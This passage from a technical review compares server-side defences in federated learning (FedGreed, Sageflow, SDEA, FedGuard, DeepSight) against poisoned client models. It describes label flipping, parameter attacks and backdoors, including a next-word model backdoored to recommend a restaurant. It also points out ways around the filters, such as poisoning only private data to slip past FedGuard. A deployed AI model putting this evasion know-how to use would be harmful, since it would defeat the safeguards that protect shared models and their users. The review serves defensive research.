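These arguments replace an assumption about the number of attackers with an assumption about the data. If the reference set represents the clients' data poorly, $d$ is large and the bound permits a bad model. The bound can be weak even when the reference set is perfect, because it only guarantees a model about as good as a typical honest client's. With skewed data, a typical client's model may be poor until the server averages it with others.

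The inequality in the proof also covers only a server that adopts one model, whereas the defence clusters the models and averages a whole group. Averaging neural networks that each have a low loss doesn't necessarily produce a model with a low loss.

### Adding models one at a time

In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), the server tests the average as it builds it. It sorts the clients' models from lowest to highest loss and starts with the best. It then averages in the second-best and measures the loss of the result on the reference set. If the loss has fallen, the server keeps the new average and tries the third model. It stops at the first model that does not lower the loss.

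If three models have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 5 on the reference set, the average of the first two might have a loss of 0.45, so a server running FedGreed would keep it. If adding the third raised the loss to 0.9, the server would discard that model and stop. At every step, the result is at least as good on the reference set as the best single model. Kritharakis and colleagues describe FedGreed as choosing the best of all these running averages, but their written algorithm stops at the first model that raises the loss, so it can miss a better average that includes later models.

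The FedGreed experiments used ten clients and skewed data, with Dirichlet parameters of 1 (mild skew) and 0.1 (strong skew). Three, five or eight clients turned malicious in the tenth of 50 rounds and either flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. The table gives average accuracy from that round on.

| Dataset and attack | Skew | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
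| MNIST, flipped labels | Mild | 97.92% | 97.91% | 96.81% |
| MNIST, flipped labels | Strong | 95.77% | 94.19% | 67.88% |
| MNIST, noise | Mild | 98.08% | 97.93% | 96.89% |
| MNIST, noise | Strong | 95.47% | 93.59% | 14.11% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | Mild | 63.16% | 61.56% | 52.47% |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | Strong | 43.52% | 37.55% | 17.42% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | Mild | 63.35% | 61.62% | 32.75% |
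| CIFAR-10, noise | Strong | 10.15% | 10.07% | 10.21% |

Without an attack, FedGreed's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 65% with mild skew and 50% with strong skew. Mild skew did little harm to its accuracy until eight of the ten clients were malicious. Even then, FedGreed was far more accurate than the other methods, none of which exceeded 11% on CIFAR-10 under either attack.

FedGreed failed when strong skew was combined with noise. Kritharakis and colleagues call this a rare vulnerability, but the failure appeared in seven of the nine settings with strong skew and noise, including all three on Fashion-MNIST. With three malicious clients on that dataset, FedGreed averaged 19.39% accuracy, while Multi-Krum, which uses no reference data, averaged 79.83%.

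These failures came from how the honest models were trained. A client with one or two classes trains its model to give the other classes almost no probability, and cross-entropy loss penalizes this so heavily that a useless model can score better. Once the server starts from a noisy model, it doesn't reconsider that choice, because it only checks whether adding another model lowers the loss. A poor match between the server's data and the clients' can't explain the failures, because the server's reference images were half of each dataset's standard test set, about 5,000 images from the same source as the clients' data.

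### Training on the reference data as well

A server with labelled data can also train on them. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, combine this training with a loss-based filter. Each round, the server draws 20 clients and gives each update a score similar to the one in Zeno++, but without rescaling the update first. It discards the lower-scoring half and takes the geometric median of the rest. It then caps the length of the merged update to limit the harm from a bad round, and trains the resulting model for ten short steps on its own data.

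Mai and colleagues deliberately gave the server poor data. For CIFAR-10, the server had 900 images from another dataset, STL-10, which lacks CIFAR-10's frog class. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, it had 900 characters generated from a cursive font at various sizes and angles, with each letter in either upper or lower case but not both. Training on either set alone gave at most about 22% accuracy. Half of the malicious clients flipped labels, and the other half reversed their updates, sometimes enlarging them tenfold.

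The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. Where the server trains, its training has a weight $\gamma$ of 0.1. This $\gamma$ is separate from the step size in Zeno.

| What the server does | No malicious clients | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median only | 73.82% | 66.12% | 8.98% |
| Median and loss filter | 71.72% | 56.56% | 9.87% |
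| Median and server training | 73.53% | 65.49% | 9.89% |
| Median, filter and server training | 71.53% | 69.88% | 52.89% |

Neither addition helped much by itself. With 30% of clients malicious, the filter lowered accuracy by almost ten points. About 14 of the 20 clients in a typical round are honest, and the server keeps only ten updates, so it always discards some honest ones. The geometric median can already handle 30% malicious clients, and Mai and colleagues suggest that it does worse with fewer honest updates. When they used the filter with plain averaging instead, a set-up they compare to Zeno++, accuracy was only 11–12% with 30% malicious clients. Zeno, by contrast, succeeded against 12 attackers out of 20, which suggests that its success depended heavily on evenly shuffled clients and well-matched reference data.

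With 60% malicious clients, the defence needs both the filter and server training. An average round has 12 malicious clients out of 20. If the filter ranked them all at the bottom, it would remove ten and leave two among eight honest clients, which the geometric median can handle. Without server training, the filter evidently doesn't rank them that well. Training regularly updates the model from a source that the attackers don't control, and Mai and colleagues describe the server as an additional honest learner. In about one round in eight, 15 or more of the clients are malicious, and even a perfect filter would leave a group that is at least half malicious. The limit on the merged update's length matters most in those rounds.

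The reference data needn't match the clients' data closely. Mai and colleagues argue that the mismatch only has to be small compared with the differences among the clients themselves, so a given mismatch is easier to tolerate when the clients' data are skewed. But the server has to choose $\gamma$, the weight it gives its own training. They write that values from 0.05 to 1 seem to be effective, yet on EMNIST with the same skew and 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 20.73% at 0.05, 74.66% at 0.1 and 79.86% at 0.2.

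Too much weight can also make the server reject honest clients' updates. Mai and colleagues tried a filter that rejects every update pointing away from the direction that reduces the server's own loss. On EMNIST with no malicious clients and $\gamma = 1$, accuracy dropped to 61.11%, compared with 84.48% with the loss filter. The model had settled at a point that fit the server's 900 cursive characters, and the server then rejected the honest updates that would have moved it away. The loss filter avoided this because it always keeps half of the clients, whatever their scores.

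## Low-confidence predictions

An honest client's model trained on skewed data can have a higher loss on the reference data than a model that gives every class the same probability. Confidence separates the two better, because the honest model assigns a high probability to nearly every answer it gives, including the wrong ones.

### Why normal training makes models confident

Cross-entropy loss rewards confidence as well as correct answers. If $z_q$ is the model's raw score for class $q$ and $p_q$ is the probability that softmax computes from it, the loss changes with the score at the rate

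$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_q} = p_q - y_q$$

where $y_q$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The rate is zero for every class only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, which softmax never quite reaches. Training therefore keeps pushing the correct class's score up and the others down, even on images that the model already classifies correctly. Once it gets all its training images right, it can still lower the loss by making its scores larger. If a model gives the right class 0.91 and each of nine others 0.01, doubling all its scores raises the 0.91 to 0.999.

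Large networks have enough parameters to become very confident in their predictions. Huang and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, write that normally trained networks are overconfident and assign high probabilities even to wrong answers.

Unfamiliar images often get confident predictions too. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, and the model has no class for "none of these". A classifier with ten animal and vehicle classes still computes a score for each class when given a photograph of a pedestrian. If its parameters are large, some of the edges and textures in the photograph will usually make one score much higher than the others.

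### How damage flattens predictions

Softmax depends on how far apart the scores are, so shrinking the scores lowers confidence even if their order stays the same. Suppose an honest model gives one class a score of 8 and the other nine a score of 0. The first class gets a probability of 0.997, and the prediction entropy is 0.03. Dividing all the scores by ten keeps the same class first but lowers its probability to 0.20 and raises the entropy to 2.26, close to the maximum of 2.30.

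The reversed-sign attack in Park and colleagues' experiments shrinks the scores far more. A malicious client sends $-0.1w$, so each layer's parameters are a tenth of their normal size, and the reduction compounds from layer to layer. In a three-layer network, like the one they used for Fashion-MNIST, the final scores shrink roughly a thousandfold. Every class then gets a probability close to 0.10 on every image. The shrinking contributes more to this low confidence than the reversed signs do. A client that sent $-w$ would scramble its model's predictions but leave the scores large, so the model might well give confident wrong answers, with low entropy and high loss.

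Wrong labels make a model's predictions less confident only if the labels are inconsistent. In one of Huang and colleagues' attacks, malicious clients change half their labels at random to any of the nine other classes. Nothing in an image indicates whether its label is wrong, so the model minimises its average loss by giving the true class 0.5 and each of the others 0.056. The entropy of that prediction is 1.79. If the clients instead change half the labels of each class to one particular wrong class, the best prediction is 0.5 for each of the two classes, with an entropy of 0.69. If they relabel every 3 as a 4, as in Park and colleagues' attack, the new labels are as easy to learn as the correct ones, and the entropy can fall almost to zero. These figures assume the model learns the general pattern. A model that trains long enough to memorise individual images can make confident predictions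 in all three cases.

Random parameters can raise or lower the entropy, depending on their size. Jiang and colleagues drew theirs between −1 and 1. One layer of their MNIST network adds up 3,136 inputs, and with these random weights the sum is typically about 32 times as large as a single input. The other layers enlarge the numbers further. The final scores are probably so far apart that softmax gives almost all the probability to one class, so a server that checks only for high entropy would accept the model. Alharbi and colleagues' SD-CSFL defence could catch it because it flags both unusually low and unusually high entropy.

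### Sageflow's entropy filter

In Sageflow, the server runs each submitted model on all $n_{\text{pub}}$ reference images and averages the entropy. If client $k$'s model has a prediction entropy of $H_k(x_j)$ on image $x_j$, its score is

$$E_k = \frac{1}{n_{\text{pub}}}\sum_{j=1}^{n_{\text{pub}}} H_k(x_j)$$

The server keeps a model only if its entropy $E_k$ is below a fixed threshold $E_{\text{th}}$, and then weights the remaining models by loss. Park and colleagues report that the threshold is easy to set because honest and reversed-sign models have very different entropies.

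Their 2021 experiments had 100 clients, each with data from two classes. The server picked 20 clients a round, and 20% of those were malicious in the label-flipping and reversed-sign attacks. In a third attack, malicious clients used model replacement to plant a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels, in every round after the 10th, or after the 1,000th on CIFAR-10. All the defences that use server data had the same 2% of the training images. The table gives averages over three runs. For the backdoor, it shows how often the trigger worked, so lower is better.

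| Attack and dataset | Plain averaging | Zeno+ | Geometric median | Sageflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sign, MNIST | 22.16% | 24.09% | 95.9% | 97.55% |
| Reversed sign, Fashion-MNIST | 33.70% | 31.08% | 68.01% | 86.65% |
| Reversed sign, CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 16.43% | 65.47% |
| Label flipping, MNIST | 93.58% | 94.11% | 96.73% | 97.60% |
| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | 81.54% | 84.03% | 83.07% | 85.14% |
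| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 58.02% | 57.88% | 65.02% | 64.46% |
| Scaled backdoor, MNIST | 99.99% | 0.45% | 67.25% | 0.39% |
| Scaled backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 99.88% | 2.94% | 66.6% | 1.71% |
| Scaled backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 98.07% | 3.07% | 86.86% | 2.14% |

Sageflow's advantage is largest against the reversed-sign attack, and it comes from the entropy filter. In Park and colleagues' charts for Fashion-MNIST, the reversed-sign models have much higher entropy than the honest ones, although early in training their loss is no higher. A flattened model, which gives all ten classes about the same probability, has a loss of about 2.30 on every image. An honest two-class model that gives each of the other eight classes a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.91 on images from those classes, or about 5.5 averaged over a balanced reference set. Its unjustified confidence raises its loss but lowers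 its entropy, so skewed data harm the entropy test less than a test based on loss.

Entropy does not help detect label flipping. The charts show similar entropies for honest models and models trained on flipped labels, and only loss separates them. Label flipping also did much less damage than the reversed-sign attack, so any defence had less to recover. On CIFAR-10, the geometric median did slightly better than Sageflow. Loss probably also explains the backdoor results, since Zeno+, which has no entropy test, did nearly as well as Sageflow. Park and colleagues report that using either the entropy filter or loss weighting alone gave much worse results than using both.

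The Sageflow paper also reports results for the attacks with slow clients, whose models arrived up to two rounds late. The server grouped models that had started from the same merged model and tested each group separately. These groups are small, so malicious clients can make up a large share of one even when they are only a fifth of all clients. Against the reversed-sign attack on CIFAR-10, Sageflow reached 63.76% accuracy, while the geometric median, applied to the same groups, reached 10.00%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, where Sageflow reached 97.27% and the median 95.78%.

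Another version used the same tests but merged each model as soon as it arrived. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.03% under the reversed-sign attack. The backdoor attack succeeded 91.34% of the time, compared with 5.56% for Sageflow. This version can still check each model against the entropy threshold, but it can't weight models by comparing their losses because it merges them one at a time.

Park and colleagues also prove a limit on the merged model's final error. Malicious clients affect the limit through the largest value, over all rounds and groups, of

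$$\Omega = \sum_{k\in M}\beta_k\,\bigl[F(w_k) - F(w^*)\bigr]$$

where $M$ is the set of malicious clients that pass the entropy filter, $\beta_k$ is client $k$'s weight, $F$ is the true loss and $w^*$ is the best possible model. The filter removes terms from the sum, and loss weighting makes the remaining terms smaller. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\Omega$ is small, however, because that depends on which attacks the filter catches. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

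### Entropy on unrelated images

Park and colleagues measured entropy on images like those the clients had trained on. Huang and colleagues asked whether honest models would still be more confident on images unrelated to the task. They trained clients on CIFAR-10 with moderately skewed data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5) and ran the models on Tiny-ImageNet.

They plotted the entropies of models from seven honest and two malicious clients under each of two attacks. When the malicious clients added noise to their parameters, their models had entropies of 2.03 and 2.08, while the honest models ranged from 0.85 to 1.46. When the malicious clients changed half their labels at random, their models had entropies of 2.03 and 2.02, while the honest models ranged from 0.82 to 1.44. Any threshold between 1.5 and 2.0 would have separated the malicious models from the honest ones in both cases.

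However, the honest clients' entropies differ by as much as 0.62, which is more than the gap of 0.57 to 0.58 between the least confident honest client and the nearest malicious one. Each honest client also has nearly the same entropy in both charts, such as 1.31 and 1.35 for the first client and 0.85 and 0.82 for the second. This suggests that a client's entropy depends partly on its data, so an honest client might exceed the threshold if the data were more skewed.

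The charts cover only two of the six attacks Huang and colleagues tested, and both should flatten predictions. They leave out Baruch and colleagues' small-shift attack, for example, which keeps the poisoned model within the normal range of honest ones.

### Choosing weights that make the merged model confident

SDEA, the defence that Huang and colleagues built on this observation, doesn't score each client's entropy separately. They considered a threshold too sensitive to the setting. Instead, the server searches for the mixture of models that gives the most confident merged model. It keeps an adjustable number $m_k$ for each client and converts these numbers into weights with softmax:

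$$a_k = \frac{e^{m_k}}{\sum_j e^{m_j}}, \qquad w = \sum_k a_k\,w_k$$

The server runs the merged model $w$ on a batch of unlabelled images and computes the average entropy of its predictions. It then works out how a small change in each $m_k$ would affect that entropy, and adjusts every $m_k$ to lower it. If giving a client more weight would make the merged model less confident, the server reduces that client's weight. The server makes 20 passes through its images each round. The clients' models don't change during the search, so the server adjusts only one number per client.

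Like the error-impact test of Fang and colleagues, SDEA judges a client by its effect on the merged model, but it can reduce the weights of several near-identical poisoned models together.

However, the server can also lower entropy in ways that don't help exclude malicious clients. When honest clients' entropies range from 0.8 to 1.5, it can give most of the weight to the one or two most confident honest clients, and the merged model then inherits their bias towards particular classes. To prevent this, SDEA also rewards varied predictions across a batch and evens out the weights of the clients it classifies as honest.

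With these additions, SDEA did better than DnC, the strongest rule without server data in most of the CIFAR-10 tests, though its lead varied with the setting. With 40% of clients malicious and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, SDEA's accuracy averaged 63.2% over the six attacks and DnC's 60.1%. With a parameter of 0.3, which means more skew, the averages were 60.9% and 60.5%. This 0.4-point difference means little because the results come from a single random seed.

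The number of images in a batch mattered more. With 20% of clients malicious, increasing it from 64 to 1,024 raised accuracy by about two points under both kinds of label flipping, but lowered it by 7 to 18 points under the four attacks on parameters. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger batches help when poisoned models are harder to distinguish from honest ones. Larger batches may also lower accuracy because the server makes fewer adjustments in the same number of passes. In practice, the server's operator wouldn't know which attack to expect, and so couldn't choose the batch size to suit it.

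### Confidence that clients measure themselves

An unpoisoned model should be most confident on its training data, which only the client has. In *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense* (Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024), each client measures its model's confidence on that data and sends the result to the server along with the model.

Their score is not the probability of the predicted class. The client calculates it from the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ of each training example:

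$$\sigma = \exp\left(-W\left(\frac{1}{2}\max\left(-\frac{2}{e},\ \frac{\ell - \ln K}{\lambda}\right)\right)\right)$$

$W$ is the Lambert function, which gives the number $v$ for which $v e^v$ equals its input, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the score changes with loss. The score is 1 when $\ell = \ln K$, the loss of a model that gives all $K$ classes equal probability. It rises to a maximum of $e$, about 2.72, at lower losses and falls towards zero at higher ones. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, an example with a loss of 0.09 scores 2.72 and one with a loss of 4.61 scores 0.54. The client averages the scores over its examples. The server then divides the clients into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and merges only the high-scoring group's models, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

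Li and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. They used the small-shift attack, two attacks that keep poisoned updates about as close to honest updates as honest updates are to each other, and random label shuffling. With the defence, accuracy was 69.18–69.94% when 25% of clients were malicious, 64.00–65.13% at 50%, and 56.48–57.79% at 75%. With 75% malicious clients, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 10.56–17.79% under the three attacks on parameters. Label shuffling did less harm, leaving plain averaging with an accuracy of at least 50.51%.

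These results depend on malicious clients reporting their scores truthfully. In the experiments, a client that altered its model's parameters ran the altered model on its training data and uploaded the score it got. A real attacker could upload any number, and the server has no way to check it. The results suggest that poisoned parameters raise a model's loss on the client's own data, even under attacks that keep the parameters close to those of honest clients. To use this in practice, the server would need a measurement it can make itself.

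Li and colleagues argue that every attack makes a model less certain. Park and colleagues' charts contradict this for consistent label flipping, at least when certainty is measured by entropy. The loss-based score probably wouldn't detect this attack either. A client that relabels all its 3s as 4s calculates the loss from its own wrong labels, so a model that has learned them gets a high score. Shuffled labels are different because they have no pattern to learn.

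The server could apply the same formula to labelled reference data. Because the score is bounded, a few examples with very large losses would affect the average score less than they affect the average loss. That might help honest clients with skewed data, although the server would still be testing their models on classes the models had never trained on.

### Giving every client the same test images to train on

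In FedGuard, a 2025 defence by Jiang and colleagues, the server sends every client a few labelled images, called the seed set, and requires the client to train on them as well as on its private data. An honest client's model should then be very confident on the seed images, whatever private data the client holds, so the server can use these images to test every client's model.

The idea comes from membership inference, a privacy attack that guesses whether an example was in a model's training data, typically from how confident the model is about it. Adding noise to the model's parameters is a known defence because it lowers the model's confidence on its training examples. Jiang and colleagues reason that poisoning a model should also lower this confidence.

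The seed set is only 0.01% of the dataset, or six or seven images for MNIST. Each client adds 100 copies of each seed image to its own data. With 30 clients, each has about 2,000 private MNIST images on average, so the copies make up roughly a quarter of its training data. Each client makes ten passes over that data per round, so it trains on each seed image 1,000 times a round, and an honest model will almost certainly memorise the seed images.

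Before the clients start training, the server builds a detector from imitation clients:

1. It trains imitation honest models on the copied seed images, and makes imitation malicious models by applying known attacks. Jiang and colleagues used 100 imitation models in total.
2. It picks one of the imitation honest models at random as the reference model.
3. It runs every imitation model on the seed images and measures in two ways how far its probabilities are from those of the reference model.
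4. It uses these two measurements to train a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of points, to separate honest models from malicious ones.

Let $C^i$ be the list of probabilities that the tested model gives the $L$ classes on image $i$, and $C^i_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's list. The first measurement is the mean squared error between them over all $N$ images:

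$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert C^i - C^i_{\text{ref}}\right\rVert_2^2$$

The second is the true-class confidence difference, which uses only the probability of the correct class $l_i$:

$$\text{TCD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|C^i[l_i] - C^i_{\text{ref}}[l_i]\right|$$

Suppose that, for one image, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of the nine other classes. The table shows the two measurements for three possible client models.

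| Client's model | MSE | TCD |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct: 0.955 for the correct class, 0.005 for each of the others | 0.0002 | 0.045 |
| Flattened: 0.10 for every class | 0.073 | 0.81 |
| Confident and wrong: 0.91 for one wrong class, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.162 | 0.90 |

The first and third models are both confident, so entropy would not separate them. FedGuard's measurements do, because the reference model supplies the right answers. The test should therefore catch models with flattened predictions as well as models whose large random parameters produce confident but unfounded predictions.

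In each round of real training, the server runs the clients' models on the seed images, takes the two measurements and passes them to the classifier. It then averages the models the classifier accepts. If the classifier rejects all of them, the server uses the one with the lowest MSE. The copies don't change the averages in either formula, so the server needs only about 200 forward passes a round for 30 MNIST clients, far fewer than Sageflow needs.

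Reproducing the defence requires care with the classifier, because the paper's written algorithm labels malicious models 0 and honest ones 1, but its update rule only works with labels of −1 and 1. With a label of 0, the malicious examples only shrink the boundary's coefficients. Jiang and colleagues presumably ran different code, since their experiments used a curved boundary instead of the straight one in the written algorithm.

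### FedGuard with nine in ten clients malicious

Jiang and colleagues made 27 of 30 clients malicious and used seven attacks: label flipping, backdoors, reversed signs, random parameters, flipped bits, small Gaussian noise and halved parameters. The two older rules that used server data, FLTrust and the loss-based rejection rule of Fang and colleagues, each had a reference set the size of the seed set. The first column of figures shows the results of plain averaging without an attack.

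| Dataset and split | No attack | FedGuard | Rejection by loss | FLTrust | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | 98.56% | 96.22% | 9.73% | 26.16% | 75.69% |
| MNIST, skewed | 97.28% | 92.93% | 9.55% | 27.42% | 64.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST, even | 90.01% | 87.87% | 9.99% | 23.62% | 63.36% |
| Fashion-MNIST, skewed | 85.92% | 84.32% | 9.80% | 46.62% | 56.07% |
| Traffic signs, even | 99.85% | 97.79% | 97.79% | 3.30% | 0.42% |
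| Traffic signs, skewed | 99.18% | 87.27% | 86.66% | 0.33% | 0.34% |

FedGuard was within three percentage points of the no-attack result on all three datasets when the data were evenly split. On the evenly split traffic signs, rejection by loss matched FedGuard's result to two decimal places, so both methods probably chose the same three honest clients. Rejection by loss failed completely on the other two datasets, even though the server gave it the number of malicious clients, which FedGuard doesn't need.

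Using only six reference images favours FedGuard. They are enough to test a model that has memorised them, but far too few to measure how well a model recognises digits in general or to train a useful reference update for FLTrust. Fang and colleagues used 100 reference images in their own tests. Repeating the comparison with a larger reference set would show how much of FedGuard's advantage comes from making clients train on the test images.

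The results with skewed data are hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, three honest clients out of 30 would together hold images of about one digit on average. If FedGuard excluded the other 27, the merged model would have learned the remaining digits from six or seven seed images, too few to include every digit. An accuracy of 92.93% therefore seems out of reach.

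A smaller MNIST test has the same problem. It used eight clients, seven of them malicious and each with a different attack, over ten rounds with the same Dirichlet parameter. FedGuard never accepted a malicious model and reached 84.82% accuracy, so all the training data apart from the seed images must have come from the one honest client. The stated split would normally give that client only one or two digits, so its data must have been much more varied than expected. The results support the claim that FedGuard can recognise these seven attacks, but they are weak evidence that it works under extreme skew.

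The smaller test also shows that accepting a few malicious models can ruin the global model, and that the type of attack accepted can matter more than the number. Rejection by loss chose one client per round and picked a malicious one in only five of the ten rounds, yet it finished at 9.53%. FLTrust accepted many more malicious models, including those with small noise and halved parameters in every round, but reached 57.87%. It never accepted models with reversed signs or flipped bits, and it accepted random parameters only once.

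FedGuard's success against backdoors is surprising, since a backdoored model normally stays confident on images without the trigger. The malicious clients altered half of their local data. If that included copies of the seed images, their models would have learned conflicting labels for some of those images, which could have lowered their confidence. Every client knows which images the server will use, so an attacker could avoid this conflict by poisoning only its private data.

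Jiang and colleagues found that FedGuard lost no accuracy compared with plain averaging when all the clients were honest. They did not test the two measurements separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. They also did not test FedGuard against an attack left out of the classifier's training, which would show whether the boundary the classifier learns from imitation attacks also works for unfamiliar ones.

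## Unusual distributions of predicted classes

A model can confidently assign every reference image to the same class. Prediction entropy doesn't reveal this because it measures each prediction separately. To detect it, the server has to measure how the model's predictions are distributed across classes over the whole reference set.

### What the average prediction shows

The predicted class distribution is the average of the model's probabilities over the $N$ reference images:

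$$\bar p_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_q(x_j)$$

Here $p_q(x_j)$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $q$ for image $x_j$. If the reference set has the same number of images from each of ten classes, a good model's average probability for each class is close to 0.10. An average far above 0.10 means the model predicts that class too often, and an average near zero means it hardly ever predicts it.

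When a model mistakes one class for another, the average probability it gives the first class falls and the average for the second rises. Suppose a malicious client relabels its horses as deer, and its model always gives 0.91 to the class it chooses and 0.01 to each of the others. The average is then 0.01 for horses, 0.19 for deer and 0.10 for each of the other eight classes. The entropy of this distribution is 2.20, barely below the maximum of 2.30, so a server that checks only the entropy could miss a change that is obvious in the individual averages. If the client also relabelled its deer as horses, every average would return to 0.10, and neither the averages nor the entropy would reveal the swap.

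The server also has to know what distribution to expect. If the reference data is labelled, it can count the examples in each class. No distribution is correct when the images belong to none of the model's classes, as with photographs of pedestrians given to a model that recognises animals and vehicles. The server can then only compare the models with one another or with the merged model they started from. Honest clients with skewed data complicate both comparisons, because their models predict the classes common in that data too often.

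### Five models and three statistics

The table compares three statistics for five hypothetical models on a labelled reference set with the same number of images from each of ten classes. For each image, every model except the one with uniform outputs gives a probability of 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the other nine. The two-class client's model classifies images of its own two classes correctly and assigns images of the other eight evenly to those two.

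| Model | Mean entropy | Entropy of the average prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, trained on balanced data | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Uniform outputs | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Always predicts one class | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.15 |
| All labels shifted by one class | 0.50 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Honest client that knows two classes | 0.50 | 1.08 | 3.70 |

Mean entropy identifies the model with uniform outputs but can't distinguish the other four from one another. The entropy of the average prediction identifies the model that always predicts one class, but it gives the uniform model the maximum score of 2.30 and makes the honest two-class client look suspicious.

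The one-class model and the model with shifted labels both have a high loss. But the uniform model, which is useless, again has a lower loss than the honest two-class client's model. A server that kept only models with a loss below 3 would accept the uniform model and reject the honest one.

The model with shifted labels matches the honest balanced model on both entropy measures, so the server needs labelled data to detect it. A server without labels could use the previous merged model's predictions instead, as long as that model was sound.

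### SDEA's reward for varied predictions

SDEA, the defence of Huang and colleagues, combines the two entropy measures. Besides lowering the mean entropy of the merged model's predictions, it raises the entropy of the average prediction over a batch, through a term they call class diversity. Their definition of entropy divides the usual one by the number of classes $K$. With $H$ as the usual entropy and $N$ images in the batch, the server minimises

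$$L = \frac{1}{K}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H\bigl(p(x_j)\bigr) - H(\bar p)\right]$$

This is a familiar quantity from information theory. Pick an image $X$ from the batch at random, then draw a class $\hat Y$ according to the model's probabilities for that image. Before anyone sees the image, the uncertainty about the class is $H(\bar p)$. Once the image is known, the uncertainty that remains is, on average, the mean entropy. The difference is the mutual information between the image and the predicted class, which measures how much the prediction depends on the image:

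$$I(X;\hat Y) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H\bigl(p(x_j)\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = -\frac{1}{K}\,I(X;\hat Y)$$

Minimising $L$ therefore maximises the mutual information. In the table, the mutual information is 1.80 for both the honest balanced model and the one with shifted labels, 0.58 for the honest two-class client, and zero for both the uniform model and the one that always predicts one class. Unlike loss, it ranks the honest two-class client above the two useless models, but it still can't detect shifted labels.

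SDEA applies this measure to the merged model. Merging clients that favour different classes tends to produce more varied predictions than using just one of them, so the diversity term favours keeping several honest clients. The batch must contain more than one image, because with a single image the two entropies are equal and cancel out. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 16 images were enough, with accuracy averaging 67.8% over the six attacks, compared with 67.7% for the usual 64 images.

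Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to see what each contributed. In this test, two of ten clients were malicious, the Dirichlet parameter was 0.5 and the server used Tiny-ImageNet. After the server has used the clients' weights to decide who is honest, the "equal shares" part divides the honest clients' combined weight evenly among them. The table averages accuracy over the two attacks that flip labels and the four that alter parameters.

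| Parts of SDEA in use | Flipped labels | Altered parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy only | 37.7% | 34.2% |
| Diversity only | 62.4% | 11.3% |
| Low entropy and diversity | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Low entropy and equal shares | 60.8% | 54.5% |
| Diversity and equal shares | 67.1% | 28.3% |
| All three | 66.8% | 68.2% |

Weighting clients by diversity alone left the model close to guessing when attackers altered parameters. This may be because damaged models with flat predictions, like the uniform model in the earlier table, have a high entropy of the average prediction, so the server can give them most of the weight. Weighting by low entropy alone did badly under both kinds of attack, probably because it favours the most confident clients.

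SDEA did as well without the entropy term as with it when attackers flipped labels, but it needed all three parts (entropy, diversity and equal shares) when they altered parameters. Under both attacks, adding equal shares to the other two parts raised accuracy by about 15 points. Much of SDEA's accuracy therefore comes from how it divides the weights rather than from mutual information.

The diversity term assumes that a good model predicts every class about equally often. That suits CIFAR-10, whose classes are the same size. In fraud detection, where an honest model should rarely predict fraud, the term would favour models that predict it too often.

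### Comparing outputs on random inputs

Huang and colleagues found that SDEA fails if the server tests models on random noise. In *DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) nevertheless use random inputs to compare models, because they assume the server has no data. The predictions don't need to make sense, since DeepSight only measures how a client's training changed the outputs of the merged model the client started from.

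Training on many examples of one class raises the model's score for that class in general, including on inputs that have nothing to do with it. To measure this, the server generates 20,000 random inputs $s_m$ and runs both models on each. For client $k$ and class $i$, it computes

$$\text{DDif}_{k,i} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}\sum_{m=1}^{20{,}000}\frac{f(s_m; w_{t+1}^k)_i}{f(s_m; w_t)_i}$$

where $f(s;w)_i$ is the probability that model $w$ gives class $i$ on input $s$. Rieger and colleagues call these ratios division differences. Suppose the merged model gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.10 on every random input, and a client that holds only 3s and 8s returns a model that gives those two 0.46 each and the others 0.01. The client's ratios are 4.6 for 3 and 8 and 0.1 for the other digits. Since the server averages ratios, inputs on which the merged model gave a class almost no probability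 can dominate the result. A rise from 0.001 to 0.1 counts as a hundredfold increase.

DeepSight uses these ratios, together with two measurements of how the last layer of each model changed, to group clients that seem to have trained on similar data. A separate test labels a model suspicious if its training changed the parameters for unusually few classes, which suggests that its training data concentrated on the backdoor. The server rejects a whole group if at least a third of its models are suspicious. It then limits the size of the remaining updates to weaken any poisoned models it missed.

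Rieger and colleagues tested DeepSight on next-word prediction, where the backdoor made the model recommend a restaurant's food, and on detecting attacks in network traffic from household devices. Without a defence, both backdoors worked every time. With DeepSight, neither ever worked, and the server rejected every poisoned model and no honest ones. The filter caught fewer poisoned models when attackers poisoned a smaller share of their training data. In the network experiments, 25 of 100 clients were malicious. The filter missed six of them when 10% of their data was poisoned and all 25 when 5% was. The size limit still kept the backdoor from working in both cases.

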